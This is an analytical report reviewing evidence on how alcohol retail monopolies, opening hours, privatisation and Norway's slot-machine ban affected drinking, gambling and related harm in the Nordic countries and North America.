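*Alcohol Availability and Crime* (Grönqvist and Niknami, 2011) used a register of criminal convictions to study the trial. It compared young men just old enough to buy alcohol with those just under 20, both in the trial counties and elsewhere. Convictions for crimes committed on Saturdays rose by 18.7%, but the increase over the whole week was too small to be statistically significant. The two results are compatible because, if crime were spread evenly over the week, a rise of 18.7% on one day would raise the weekly total by less than 3%, which would be easy to miss. Survey answers fit the same pattern, with Saturday drinking up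 by 14.3% and weekday drinking unchanged.

Wine keeps, so people can buy Saturday's bottle on Thursday if shops close at the weekend. Ben-David and Bos argue that Saturday opening can still increase drinking because some people do not plan that far ahead, or plan to drink less and then change their minds. A closed shop helps these people limit their drinking. To test this explanation, Ben-David and Bos looked at borrowing by low-income households. One of their comparison groups was again 18- and 19-year-olds, who could borrow money but not buy alcohol.

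Among 20- to 25-year-olds in the trial counties, debts to pawnbrokers and ordinary lenders rose by an average of 502 kronor, or 11.3%. Pawn borrowing increased particularly on Mondays, which suggests people had run short of money over the weekend. Young people were also more likely to be unemployed or depend on welfare. Employed people's borrowing rose no more than that of the unemployed, who had time to shop on any day. This is evidence against the possibility, which Ben-David and Bos considered, that longer hours had simply helped people too busy to shop during the week.

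They estimate that young buyers spent only about 112 kronor on the extra alcohol, so the buyers' debts rose by up to four and a half times that amount. This ratio is less reliable than the rise in debt because debt can build up over months, and the ratio depends on the period over which the extra spending is counted. The Monday borrowing is better evidence that some of the purchases were impulsive.

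Systembolaget later lengthened its opening hours in some municipalities but not others. Avdic and von Hinke (2021), in *Extending alcohol retailers' opening hours*, found that purchases rose by about 2% for each extra hour a week, with no matching rise in harm to health or in crime. That effect is large compared with the Saturday trial, where an extra day raised sales by only 4%. Part of the difference may come from people who shop in the next town when its shop stays open later. If so, sales in the town with longer hours would rise more than drinking did, which would also help to explain why harm did not rise. The result still challenges the assumption that every increase in sales does measurable harm. Grönqvist and Niknami's study suggests that some of the harm may be visible only on particular days and among young men.

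### Finland's disputed reform

Before 2018, Finnish grocers could sell beer and cider of up to 4.7% alcohol. A new alcohol act that year raised the limit to 5.5% and let them sell ready-mixed drinks made with spirits, such as the "long drink". The government also raised alcohol taxes by about 10% in 2018. Researchers disagree about whether the act led Finns to drink more.

Movendi International's *Finland* (2019) reported that the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare (THL) had initially found a slight rise in consumption that was not statistically significant. NordAN's *Alcohol-related deaths and liver disease increased after the 2018 alcohol law reform* (2022) describes THL's full evaluation three years later, which used a statistical model to separate the effect of the 2018 alcohol law from that of the tax rise and other influences. THL estimated that the law had increased recorded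 consumption by about 3%.

About 160 more Finns a year died from alcohol-related diseases and poisoning in 2019 and 2020 than in 2017. Among men, deaths from alcohol-related liver disease were 12% higher in 2019 than in 2017, and 22% higher in 2020. Deaths rose faster than average consumption, and THL took this as a sign that heavy drinkers had increased their drinking more than other people.

The economists Kosonen, Jysmä and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion about consumption in *Vuoden 2018 alkoholilain uudistuksen vaikutuksista*. They compared sales records from Alko and two grocery groups with about 90% of the Finnish market against sales at Systembolaget, which had followed similar trends before 2018. Grocers soon sold about five times as much of the newly permitted drinks as Alko had sold before the reform. But their sales of weaker beer and cider fell by a similar amount,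 and Alko's sales of the newly permitted drinks fell by about two-thirds.

Alko also lost sales of drinks the reform did not cover. Its sales fell relative to Systembolaget's, by 18% for stronger beer, cider and mixed drinks, 4% for wine and 5% for spirits. Kosonen and colleagues suggest that people who could get their long drinks at the supermarket made fewer trips to Alko, and so bought less of everything else there. They found no increase in total consumption and possibly a slight fall.

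The tax rise may account for much of the disagreement. THL tried to estimate the law's effect apart from the tax, whereas Kosonen and colleagues compared Finnish sales, which reflect both, with Swedish sales. Finnish prices rose by less than 5% that year. Stockwell and colleagues use Swedish estimates in which a 1% price rise cuts purchases of wine by 0.57%, beer by 0.79% and spirits by 0.96%. At those rates, a 4% price rise would cut purchases by between 2% and 4%, about enough to hide a 3% increase caused by the law.

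Kosonen and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at 2012, when taxes rose but the sales rules stayed the same. They found no significant fall in consumption. However, their estimates were imprecise, and beer and cider sales appeared to rise with price, whereas a tax increase would normally reduce them. The 2012 test is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the tax as an explanation.

Each research team also had to estimate what Finns would have drunk without the reform. THL based its estimate on Finland's own past, so it could have attributed the effect of some other change in 2018 to the law. Comparing Finland with Sweden avoids this error only if the other change affected both countries. Kosonen and colleagues had millions of sales records, but they were still comparing two countries, and a gap of 2% or 3% between them can have many causes. They acknowledge that their data could not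 reliably establish a small change in the total.

The deaths are harder to reconcile with flat consumption. Kosonen and colleagues did not study harm directly. They inferred that it had probably not increased because total consumption had not, but accepted that a small group might be drinking more while others drank less. THL's death figures have weaknesses too. They compare later years with 2017 alone and have no control country, and the 2020 figure includes the first year of the pandemic. Liver disease usually takes many years to develop, although drinking more can quickly kill someone whose liver is already badly damaged.

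Men's liver deaths had risen 12% by 2019, before the pandemic. This is a reason to take THL's concern about heavy drinkers seriously, but it doesn't establish that the reform caused the rise. Grocery loyalty-card data that Kosonen and colleagues discuss suggest a different pattern, with alcohol purchases rising somewhat in higher income groups and falling in lower ones. Those data exclude purchases at Alko, so they cannot settle the question.

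There is clearer evidence about what teenagers drank after the reform than about how much they drank. *Alcoholic beverage preferences among teenagers in Finland* (Lintonen, Ahtinen and Konu, 2020) found that use of the newly available drinks rose after the reform, especially among people below the legal age. THL reported that a long decline in under-age drinking stalled between 2017 and 2019 and then seemed to resume.

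Finland went further in 2024, when it let grocers sell fermented drinks of up to 8%. *Skål på finska* (November 2026), from the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro, argues that Finnish liberalisation has not increased consumption or deaths in the way critics feared, and that Sweden should follow.

Timbro has a reasonable case on consumption. Finnish drinking has generally fallen since 2007, and it resumed falling after the small rise in 2018. Sweden's record also offers some support. An earlier Timbro report lists changes that relaxed Sweden's rules after 1990, including a wider range of drinks at Systembolaget, a 38% cut in beer tax in 1997 and Saturday opening. Swedish consumption nevertheless fell from 10.5 litres of pure alcohol per person in 2004 to 9.2 litres in 2016. These trends do not show that looser rules were harmless, because consumption might have fallen further under stricter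 ones. THL attributes part of the Finnish decline after 2018 to higher taxes and the pandemic.

The more serious problem for Timbro's argument is that the same rule would change much more in Sweden. Finland's 2018 reform opened only 3.2% of Alko's sales to competition, since grocers already sold the most popular beers. Swedish grocers cannot sell drinks above 3.5% alcohol. If they could sell beer as strong as Finnish grocers can, Systembolaget would lose its monopoly on most strong beer. Nilsson reported in 2008 that strong beer accounted for 29% of all the alcohol Swedes drank. Finland in 1969 may be the closer precedent. Kosonen and colleagues warn against using their results to predict what would happen if grocers could sell wine.

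### Modelling the end of Systembolaget

None of the Nordic alcohol monopolies has been abolished, so estimates of the effects of abolition have to come from models. The Swedish public health institute commissioned one from a team that included Norström. In *Alkoholmonopol och folkhälsa*, Holder, Agardh and colleagues (2008) expected consumption to rise considerably and heavy drinkers and the young to be harmed most. Stockwell and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, updated the modelling ten years later.

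They considered two replacements for Systembolaget. In one, private liquor shops take over and the number of shops triples. In the other, all of Sweden's 6,900 grocery shops sell alcohol. For each case they estimated how far prices, opening hours, promotion and the number of outlets would change, took the effect of each change from earlier studies, and added the effects together.

| What changes | Private liquor shops | Effect on recorded sales | Grocery shops | Effect on recorded sales |
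|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets | 3 times as many | +9.5% | 16 times as many | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | 12 hours | +1.0% | 14 hours | +1.2% |
| Opening hours, Monday to Saturday | 44% longer | +3.8% | 68% longer | +4.8% |
| Average prices | 1.4–6.0% higher | −2.8% | 0.7–3.0% higher | −1.4% |
| Cheapest prices | 12.5–20.6% lower | +13.3% | 15.6–25.7% lower | +16.7% |
| Promotion | Moderate increase | +2.5% | Larger increase | +5.0% |
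| Sum of the effects | | +27.3% | | +42.7% |

Stockwell and colleagues report smaller increases than these sums, because they allow for Swedes buying less alcohol from abroad and from other unrecorded sources if it were easier to get at home. They estimate that total consumption would rise by 20% with private liquor shops and by 31% with grocery sales. A 20% rise would take Sweden from 9.2 litres a head to about 11, close to the level in Denmark and Germany, which have no monopoly.

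Most of the increase comes from two assumptions, about the number of outlets and the price of the cheapest drinks, which together make up more than three-quarters of the sum in each case. The evidence for both comes partly from places with very different markets. Two of the outlet studies covered increases in outlet numbers much smaller than threefold or sixteenfold. To account for this, Stockwell and colleagues assumed that each additional shop has a smaller effect than the one before, a pattern they found in Canadian data.

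The assumption about cheap drinks comes almost entirely from Canada. In British Columbia, which has both private and government liquor shops, the cheapest beer was about 20% cheaper in the private ones. Stockwell and colleagues combined that gap with a study from Saskatchewan, where a 1% fall in the minimum price of beer raised consumption by about 1.4%. Together, these figures imply that Swedes would drink about 28% more beer because the cheapest brands had become cheaper, even though average prices rose.

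By the same arithmetic, if the cheapest prices stayed where they were, total consumption would rise by about 10% with private liquor shops and 19% with grocery sales. A privatised Sweden with a strict legal minimum price might therefore avoid about half of the predicted increase in the liquor-shop case. Grocers also do not always compete as hard on price as the model implies. After Finland's 2018 law, THL estimated that strong beer became only about 8% cheaper, excluding the effect of the tax rise, and named weak price competition as one reason why the law had a small effect on consumption.

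Stockwell and colleagues accept that a government could in theory regulate private sellers strictly enough to prevent the harm, but they argue, as Room does, that private firms lobby against such rules. Scotland's parliament voted for a minimum price in 2012, and legal challenges from the industry delayed it for six years. A government that owns the shops can instead change prices by regulation. This is probably the best argument for keeping Systembolaget, but it depends on a prediction about how lobbyists and politicians will behave, which the model does not measure.

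The estimates also depend on the choice to add the effects together. Studies from the United States, Australia and Canada suggest that several changes made at once have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, because people who already drink more due to one change have less reason to respond to the next. Norström and others have argued instead that the effects multiply. Stockwell and colleagues took the middle course of adding them and did not report results under either alternative. Their margins of error, 15–25% for private liquor shops and 25–37% for grocery sales, therefore reflect uncertainty in the studies they used but not in their assumptions, which they say may matter more.

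They used two methods to estimate how many deaths the extra drinking would cause. The first applied international estimates of how the risk of each disease rises with intake, and assumed, much as the total consumption model does, that the distribution of light and heavy drinkers shifts with average consumption. It predicted 763 extra deaths a year with private liquor shops and 1,234 with grocery sales. The second used the relationship between Swedish consumption and Swedish deaths from 1987 to 2015, and predicted 850 and 1,418 respectively.

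This agreement, which Stockwell and colleagues find reassuring, is weaker evidence than it appears because the two methods count different deaths and start from the same predicted rise in drinking. The Swedish method covered only liver cirrhosis, injuries and suicide, while the international method also included cancers, heart disease and several other conditions. If the predicted rise in drinking is too high, both totals are too high.

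The model deals with abolition, whereas Sweden has changed its system gradually. Timbro notes that the government has introduced farm sales, which let producers sell their own alcohol directly to visitors. WHO expects the volumes to be too small to pose a significant threat to health and is more concerned about the legal consequences. Sweden justifies its monopoly on health grounds, and that justification becomes harder to defend if it makes exceptions for its own farmers while foreign producers still have to sell through the monopoly.

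## Ending alcohol monopolies in North America

Unlike the Nordic countries, several American states and Canadian provinces have given up their alcohol monopolies, at least for some drinks. When national prohibition ended, each state could either sell alcohol itself or license private sellers. Gruenewald notes that no state took over the whole trade. Most monopolies covered spirits and sometimes wine, while private shops sold beer. Ending a monopoly therefore usually meant moving one kind of drink out of state shops when people could already buy another kind at grocery stores.

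### What the 44% figure measures

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from Hahn and colleagues, who reviewed 17 studies of 12 privatisations for the Community Guide, an American programme that assesses public health measures. Sales per head of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4%, with the middle half of the estimates running from 4.5% to 122.5%. Sales of other alcoholic drinks in the same places fell by a median of 2.2%.

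The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* sets out the evidence behind the review, including the results of each study. Two research teams studied some of the privatisations.

| Place and date | Drink privatised | Estimated change in its sales | Second team's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1969 | Medium beer | +242% | |
| Maine, 1971 | Wine | +137% | +305% |
| Idaho, 1971 | Wine | +150% | +190% |
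| Montana, 1979 | Wine | +75% | |
| West Virginia, 1981 | Wine | +48% | |
| Iowa, 1985 | Wine | +93% | +0.5% |
| Alabama, 1973 and 1980 | Wine | +42% | |
| New Hampshire, 1978 | Wine | +13% | |
| Iowa, 1987 | Spirits | +9.5% | +0.7% |
| Alberta, in stages to 1994 | All drinks | Spirits +12%, wine −1%, beer +1% | |
| Quebec, 1978 | Some wine | +10.5% | −8% |
| Quebec, 1983–84 | More wine | −1% | |

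The largest increases in North America occurred where people had drunk very little wine and very few shops sold it. Idaho went from 70 wine outlets to 1,000 and Maine from 65 to 1,400. A large percentage rise is easier to reach from a low starting point. Adults in Idaho drank 1.13 litres of pure alcohol a year as wine, 190% more than the 0.39 litres expected from the earlier trend. Adults in Maine drank about 10.5 litres a year as beer and spirits at the time. If people in Idaho drank similar amounts, nearly tripling their wine consumption raised their total drinking by only about 7%. Quebec's 1978 reform affected no more than 4% of the alcohol market, so even a large effect would hardly have shown in total consumption.

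A 44% rise in sales of one drink therefore means a much smaller rise in total drinking. The effect on the total depends mainly on how much of a population's alcohol comes from the privatised drink. Americans get much more of their alcohol from spirits than from wine, but the estimates for spirits are all 12% or less.

### Two results for Iowa

Iowa let private shops sell wine from July 1985 and spirits from March 1987. Wagenaar and Holder compared monthly shipments to Iowa's retailers with those in the other 47 contiguous states. They estimated that wine sales rose by 93%, and that spirits sales later rose by 9.5% while wine sales fell by 12%. Mulford and Fitzgerald studied the same events and found that sales of each drink jumped, then returned to roughly their old level after about three years. They estimated long-term changes of 0.5% for wine and 0.7% for spirits, neither distinguishable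 from zero.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that the teams disagreed because they used different statistical models, covered different periods and classified drinks differently. Wagenaar and Holder counted wine coolers (weak mixtures of wine and fruit juice) as wine. Their 93% figure also covers the first 44 months, mostly within the three-year jump that the other team saw. If the jump was temporary, both teams could be partly right. Wagenaar and Holder had the stronger design, because Mulford and Fitzgerald's early work had no comparison states.

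The choice between the two Iowa estimates affects the review's median, which is the midpoint between 42% for Alabama and about 47% for wine in Iowa. Hahn and colleagues got the Iowa figure by averaging the two teams' results. The median would be 45% with Wagenaar and Holder's estimate alone and about 28% with Mulford and Fitzgerald's.

There is much less evidence on harm. Hahn and colleagues found only two studies of privatisation that measured it. In Iowa, deaths from liver cirrhosis fell by 5.5% and night-time crashes by 1.6%, but the baseline year was 1985, when private wine sales had already begun, and there was no comparison state. In Alberta, traffic deaths appeared to fall by 11%, but the margin of error ranged from a 34% fall to a 19% rise.

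The Community Preventive Services Task Force, the panel of outside experts that oversees the Community Guide, nevertheless recommended against further privatisation, citing strong evidence. Its *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* (2011) justifies this with the total consumption model. This argument is reasonable where total drinking clearly rose. It gives much less support for a recommendation about spirits, because the spirits estimates were small and the rise in wine sales was sometimes a small part of all drinking.

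Later reviews have mostly relied on the same studies. Guindon, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, examined earlier reviews and concluded that privatisation is associated with higher sales. They traced 16 separate studies of privatisation, 15 of which were already in Hahn and colleagues' review, and described the evidence as somewhat dated.

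Gapstur, Mariosa and colleagues (2025) report in *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* that experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, found "sufficient evidence" that government monopolies reduce drinking, their term for an established causal link. They drew on 13 studies, including one in which alcohol consumption rose by 9% after Poland dissolved its monopoly in 1990. All 13 looked at the weakening or ending of a monopoly, since governments have set up few new ones in recent decades. The finding is therefore a better guide for a state deciding whether to keep its monopoly than for a state considering a new one, because creating a monopoly would mean closing private shops that people already use.

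### Washington State's experiment

In November 2011, 58% of voters in Washington State backed Initiative 1183, which ended a 79-year-old state monopoly on spirits the following June. Supermarkets, drugstores and other shops of more than 10,000 square feet could then sell spirits, as could the buyers of the old state shops' licences. Private shops already sold beer and wine.

Phillips, Rodriguez and colleagues report in *Washington's Liquor License System and Alcohol-Related Adverse Health Outcomes* that the number of shops selling spirits rose from about 330 to over 1,400. The number in King County, which includes Seattle, rose from 72 to 408. The state shops had closed at 9 p.m. on weekdays, while private ones could sell until 2 a.m.

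The initiative also made spirits more expensive. The state had marked up every bottle by 51.9% and then added taxes. The new law kept the taxes but replaced the markup with a 10% fee on distributors and a 17% fee on retailers. Both also needed to make a profit. The Alcohol Research Group (2019), a Californian research institute, found that by 2014 the price of a standard 750 ml bottle had risen by 15% and that of a 1.75-litre bottle by 4.7%. By 2016 the increases were nearly 20% and about 12%.

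Ending the monopoly made spirits in Washington easier to buy but more expensive, so the effect on sales depended on which change mattered more. *Deregulation through Direct Democracy* (Illanes and Moshary, 2019), a preliminary draft, estimated that take-home sales of spirits rose by about 13%, after adjusting for the season and the existing upward trend. A comparison with Oregon, which kept its monopoly, gave a similar figure. The Columbian's *More liquor for sale in Washington; prices up* (2014) reported a much smaller rise in the first 16 months, of 1.1 million litres out of 42 million, or less than 3%. Some of that rise came from population growth. Illanes and Moshary's data run to 2016, so the difference may partly reflect later growth.

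Greater availability can have a large effect on purchases even when the net rise is small. If people in Washington responded to prices as Swedes do in the estimates that Stockwell and colleagues used, the 11% average price rise that Illanes and Moshary found would have cut spirits purchases by about a tenth. The extra shops and longer hours must then have raised purchases by about 26% to produce a net rise of 13%, or by about 15% for a net rise of 3%, so the new fees may have prevented much of the extra drinking that the new shops would otherwise have caused.

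Data on individual households show much larger increases. *Washington's privatization of liquor* (Barnett, Coe and colleagues, 2020) compared households in Washington's metropolitan areas with households in ten states that kept their monopolies. Gapstur and colleagues report its estimate as a 26% rise in monthly alcohol purchases from shops per household. In a panel of households that record their own shopping, Illanes and Moshary found that the share buying spirits in a given month rose from 7.6% to 15.1% around the time of the change. The amount of alcohol bought as spirits per person rose by 62%.

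The 62% increase cannot apply to the whole state, because official sales rose far less. The panel had few very poor or very rich households, and the estimate covers only a few months, when supermarket spirits were a novelty. People may also be more likely to record a bottle when they buy it with their groceries. The panel is more useful for showing who bought more. Purchases grew most among households that had already spent the most on spirits, as the total consumption model predicts.

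*Survey Estimates of Changes in Alcohol Use Patterns* (Kerr, Williams and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at the Alcohol Research Group, points the other way. It found no change in how much alcohol people said they drank, less drinking of spirits and a shift towards more moderate habits. However, Phillips and colleagues note that the survey also found people drinking more spirits on the days when they drank them. Washington legalised cannabis and cut its beer tax in the same period, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the new shops.

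Cross-border shopping complicates comparisons of sales. Illanes and Moshary cite evidence that Oregon's shops near the border gained revenue when Washington's prices rose. Washington's sales figures leave out its residents' purchases in Oregon, so they understate how much residents bought. Comparing Washington with Oregon makes the error worse, because those purchases count as Oregon sales.

#### Injuries

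Phillips and colleagues compared hospital admissions in 39 Washington counties and 36 Oregon counties over the ten quarters before and the ten quarters after the change. They found no detectable change in admissions for alcohol-related disorders such as withdrawal and liver disease, or in statewide admissions for accidental injuries. But in metropolitan counties, where most of the new shops opened, admissions for accidental injuries rose by 0.289 per 1,000 residents per quarter more than in Oregon. The researchers estimated that this amounted to about 17,500 extra admissions over two and a half years.

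This pattern is plausible because even a drink or two raises the risk of injury, while liver disease takes years to develop. The size of the effect is harder to believe. Washington's counties had averaged 1.65 accidental injury admissions per 1,000 residents per quarter, so the increase is equal to about a sixth of that total, which includes many falls that have nothing to do with alcohol. If drinking played a part in a quarter of the admissions, for example, those admissions would have had to rise by about 70%.

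Injury trends in Washington and Oregon had also differed slightly before the change. Phillips and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with matched counties from other states and with a synthetic control, and got slightly larger estimates. A narrower and more believable measure, injuries for which the hospital also recorded intoxication, rose by 23% in metropolitan counties. Such records were rare, and a fifth of the quarterly county figures were zero. Phillips and colleagues call their results exploratory because they did not register their analysis in advance.

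Illanes and Moshary found no corresponding rise in drunk driving or emergency room visits. Supporters of privatisation give this finding more weight. Kimball's *Privatization that worked*, a paper for the free-market Washington Policy Center, lists newspaper editorials that had predicted more drunk driving, domestic violence and liver disease, and argues that they were wrong. Opponents did overstate the likely damage, and nobody has found a large increase in harm across the state. But this is weak evidence that the new shops did no harm, because crime and road deaths also change for other reasons. The price increase may also have prevented some of the harm.

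#### Did drinkers benefit?

The usual case for privatisation is that customers get better service. Illanes and Moshary tried to measure this by weighing the convenience of nearby shops against higher prices and a much narrower choice of products. They estimated that the median resident was worse off, while people in dense areas such as Seattle, where the most shops opened, gained more. Their measure covers only the value of spirits to buyers, not any damage to health.

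Illanes and Moshary's estimate that most consumers lost out is shaky. They took their figures for how drinkers value price and distance from a study of Pennsylvania, and they admit that such a loss is hard to reconcile with higher sales. People who buy more after prices rise presumably value the convenience. However, the Alcohol Research Group found that about 20% of those who had voted to end the monopoly later changed their minds.

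### Partial privatisation in western Canada

Alberta went further than Washington, privatising sales in stages from the 1970s until 1994. *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets* reports that the number of outlets grew from 310 to 983 within ten years. According to the Community Guide, Alberta's total alcohol sales rose by about 5% relative to the rest of Canada, mostly because of spirits.

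That is less than studies of outlet numbers would suggest. Guindon and colleagues report Canadian estimates that a 10% increase in outlets raises drinking by 0.7% to 1.9%. If that relationship held for a tripling of outlets, drinking in Alberta would have risen by roughly 8% to 25%. Only the lower figure is within the margin of error of the actual estimate. The gap is consistent with Stockwell and colleagues' assumption that each extra shop has a smaller effect on drinking.

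Between 2003 and 2008, British Columbia kept its government liquor shops but let many more private ones open. Stockwell and his colleagues compared local areas where the number of private shops had grown by different amounts. They estimated that alcohol-related deaths rose by 3.25% for each 20% increase in the density of private shops. On this estimate, an area that went from 10 to 12 private shops per 100,000 people would have about 103 alcohol-related deaths instead of 100.

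Comparing areas within one province has an advantage over comparing states, because all the areas have the same taxes and drinking laws. However, private owners chose where to open, so the new shops may have followed demand.

### Ontario's strike and its new shops

In Ontario, the government-owned Liquor Control Board of Ontario (LCBO) sells more than half of all alcohol by volume. The province began letting grocers sell alcohol in 2015. Wan, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the LCBO strike on Ontario emergency department visits*, cite a study in which emergency department visits caused entirely by alcohol rose 6% more in areas that got grocery sales than in areas that did not. They cite another Ontario study in which a 10% increase in access to alcohol shops was associated with a 4% increase in alcohol-related visits, even among people with no history of alcohol problems severe enough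 to need care.

In July 2024 a strike closed all 680 LCBO shops for 18 days. The closure is a useful test because it began and ended abruptly for reasons unrelated to drinking. But bars, grocers, wineries and The Beer Store, a private chain, stayed open, as did the private shops that sell under the LCBO's name in smaller communities.

Wan and colleagues counted alcohol-related visits using a system that covers nearly all of Ontario's emergency departments and searches for words such as "alcohol" in the reason staff record when a patient arrives. There were 61.2 visits a day in the two months before the strike, 45.6 during it and 61.1 afterwards. After adjusting for the day of the week, they estimated an immediate fall of 24%, with a margin of error from 12% to 34%. Over the same weeks in 2023, visits rose slightly, from 60.7 a day to 64.8. If they would have risen at the same rate without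 the strike, the fall was about 30%.

Other explanations are unlikely because any other cause would have had to start and stop with the strike across the whole province. Stocking up beforehand would have made the fall smaller. Wan and colleagues also cite a comparison in north-western Ontario, where an area whose LCBO shops closed on certain days in 2022 and 2023 had fewer police and ambulance calls than one whose shops stayed open.

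The effect on total harm is harder to judge. Alcohol caused about 259,000 emergency visits in Ontario in 2020, or roughly 700 a day, so the system picked up less than a tenth of the total. It mostly identifies people who arrive drunk or in withdrawal and will miss most of the falls, fights and illnesses that alcohol contributes to. The strike also lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for drinkers to settle into new habits or for rates of chronic disease to change. It is better evidence about availability than about ownership, since a strike at a private chain of the same size might have had the same effect.

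Ontario then moved in the opposite direction by expanding private alcohol sales. In May 2024 the government had announced that it would bring forward the expansion, originally planned for 2026. Convenience stores could sell beer, wine, cider and ready-mixed drinks from late that summer, and all eligible grocery and big-box stores could do so by November. Wan and colleagues put the expansion at 8,500 private retailers, a 289% increase.

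Guindon and colleagues expect alcohol sales to rise as a result. They also think competition may push prices down, whereas Washington's fees pushed prices up, which probably restrained drinking there. If prices do fall, Ontario will have made alcohol both cheaper and easier to buy.

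## State gambling monopolies in Norway, Sweden and Finland

Norway, Sweden and Finland have used state companies to control gambling as well as alcohol. Norsk Tipping, Svenska Spel and Veikkaus, respectively, ran much of the legal gambling in these countries, on the theory that people would gamble more safely with the state than with private firms. Gambling is a harder test of supply control than alcohol, partly because a small share of customers account for so much of the money lost.

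Norway's gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, reports in *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026) that about 5,100 of Norsk Tipping's 2.35 million customers lost more than 10,000 kroner (about $1,000) in a typical month of 2025. These losses total at least 612 million kroner a year, so a group equal to 0.2% of customers supplied at least 6% of the company's revenue (stakes minus winnings). At Norsk Rikstoto, which has the monopoly on horse betting, fewer than 1% of active customers were at high risk of gambling problems, but they supplied more than 15% of revenue in five months of the year. Protecting such customers therefore costs a gambling company a disproportionate share of its revenue.

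Foreign competitors are also easier to reach in gambling than in alcohol. A Swede who wants to avoid Systembolaget has to travel or order from abroad, but can use a foreign online casino as easily as the state's. Governments therefore watch the channelling rate, the share of gambling that takes place with legally authorised operators. A state company that sets strict limits may lose players to websites without them.

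Norsk Tipping's surplus pays for sport, culture and voluntary organisations. Under disinterested management, no manager gains by selling more, but football clubs still benefit when gambling sales rise. Swedish towns had the same problem with profits from spirits in the nineteenth century.

### Norway removes its slot machines

*Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) describes how the government let more private operators run slot machines in the 1990s and set no limit on winnings, while machines that took banknotes replaced those that took only coins. By 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 machines in places such as shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) reports that the machines brought in 45% of all gambling revenue in 2005, although only 20–25%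 of people had played one that year.

Treatment services were seeing more people with gambling problems, so the government decided to give Norsk Tipping a monopoly on the machines. The private operators sued, and the case went through all three levels of Norway's courts and the court of the European Free Trade Association. While the case was still running, the government banned banknote slots on the machines from 1 July 2006. Players then had to use coins, which slowed them down and could force them to leave the machine to get change. The government won in the Supreme Court, and the private machines disappeared at the end of June 2007.

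Norsk Tipping introduced its replacement terminals, called Multix, mainly from 2009, and there were about a fifth as many of them. Players needed a personal card, and all the terminals connected to a central server, so Norsk Tipping could add up a player's losses nationwide and stop play at a fixed maximum. The owner of a few private machines could not have done this. Players could also set lower limits or exclude themselves.

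For about two years, Norway had hardly any slot machines outside bingo halls. Studies of those years measure the effect of removing a product, not of having a state company sell it.

### How much gambling and harm fell

The banknote ban alone seems to have had a large effect on teenagers. Rossow and Marianne Bang Hansen compared school surveys from before and after it. *Responsible product design*, a review of research on safer games, reports that they found fewer gambling problems after the ban. The proportion of teenagers who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. The heaviest players cut back most, unlike the heaviest drinkers in Lithuania in 2020. But the surveys had no comparison country, and Engebø and colleagues suggest that the public debate about gambling may have discouraged some people from playing.

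*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (Lund, 2009) surveyed 1,293 adults who had played electronic gaming machines (EGMs), before and after Norway removed the machines in 2007. After the removal, they gambled less and had fewer gambling problems. Even the most active players cut back. Lund found no sign of an illegal market in machines or of people replacing them with other games. Players also did less of some other kinds of gambling, which Lund took to mean that playing one game encourages people to play others. Similarly, in Finland, people who made fewer trips to Alko for long drinks also bought less wine.

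Lund's second round came only months after the machines were removed. People who gamble heavily at one time often gamble less later, so some of the improvement might have happened without the ban. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found a positive effect on only around half of the machines' frequent users.

Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by 69%, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while gambling revenue fell by 33%. Engebø and colleagues see this as support for the total consumption model. If the square rule for heavy drinkers also applied to gambling, a 33% fall in average losses would reduce the number of heavy gamblers by about 54%. When Britain's national lottery began, average household spending on gambling doubled and the proportion of households spending excessively rose fourfold, which fits the rule even better.

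Helpline calls are an imperfect measure of harm because they also depend on publicity. South Dakota is a cleaner test because its gambling machines were turned off for three months and then turned back on. Inquiries and treatment fell rapidly during the closure and rose again afterwards, though not to their earlier level, according to *Using the Synthetic Control Method to Evaluate the Impact of a Land-Based Gambling Ban on Crime*.

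### Where the players went

Engebø and colleagues combined twice-yearly telephone surveys covering 28,251 Norwegians from 2005 to 2018. The table gives their estimates of the share of people who had gambled in the previous year.

| Type of gambling | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines, later Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
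| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Between the first two periods, the share of people playing slot machines fell by about 17 percentage points, while the shares in the last three rows of the table rose by 2.1 points in total. Even if all the new players in those rows were former machine players, they would make up only about an eighth of the people who stopped playing machines. However, few people answered the telephone surveys, and the overall response rate in June 2010 was 10%.

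These figures also count everyone equally, however much they lose, so a few thousand heavy gamblers could have moved online without changing the table much. Internet gambling was the only exception to the general fall that Lund found. Among gamblers in treatment, playing slot machines became less common, while sports betting and online games became more common. Science Norway's *Online betting reawakens old gambling problems* reports that a majority of these patients had played slot machines before the ban and a third did so afterwards, and argues that other games quickly replaced the machines.

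Games other than slot machines could account for a larger share of cases but fewer cases overall, because the total fell so much. If helpline callers resembled these patients, about 440 of the 657 calls in 2008 concerned other games. That would be an increase since 2005 only if slot machines had accounted for nearly 80% of the 2005 calls. Some players clearly moved to other games, but probably far fewer than stopped or cut back.

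Surveys of problem gambling are less clear. The table shows the percentage of Norwegians who scored three or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index questionnaire, a score that indicates at least a moderate risk.

| 2005 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

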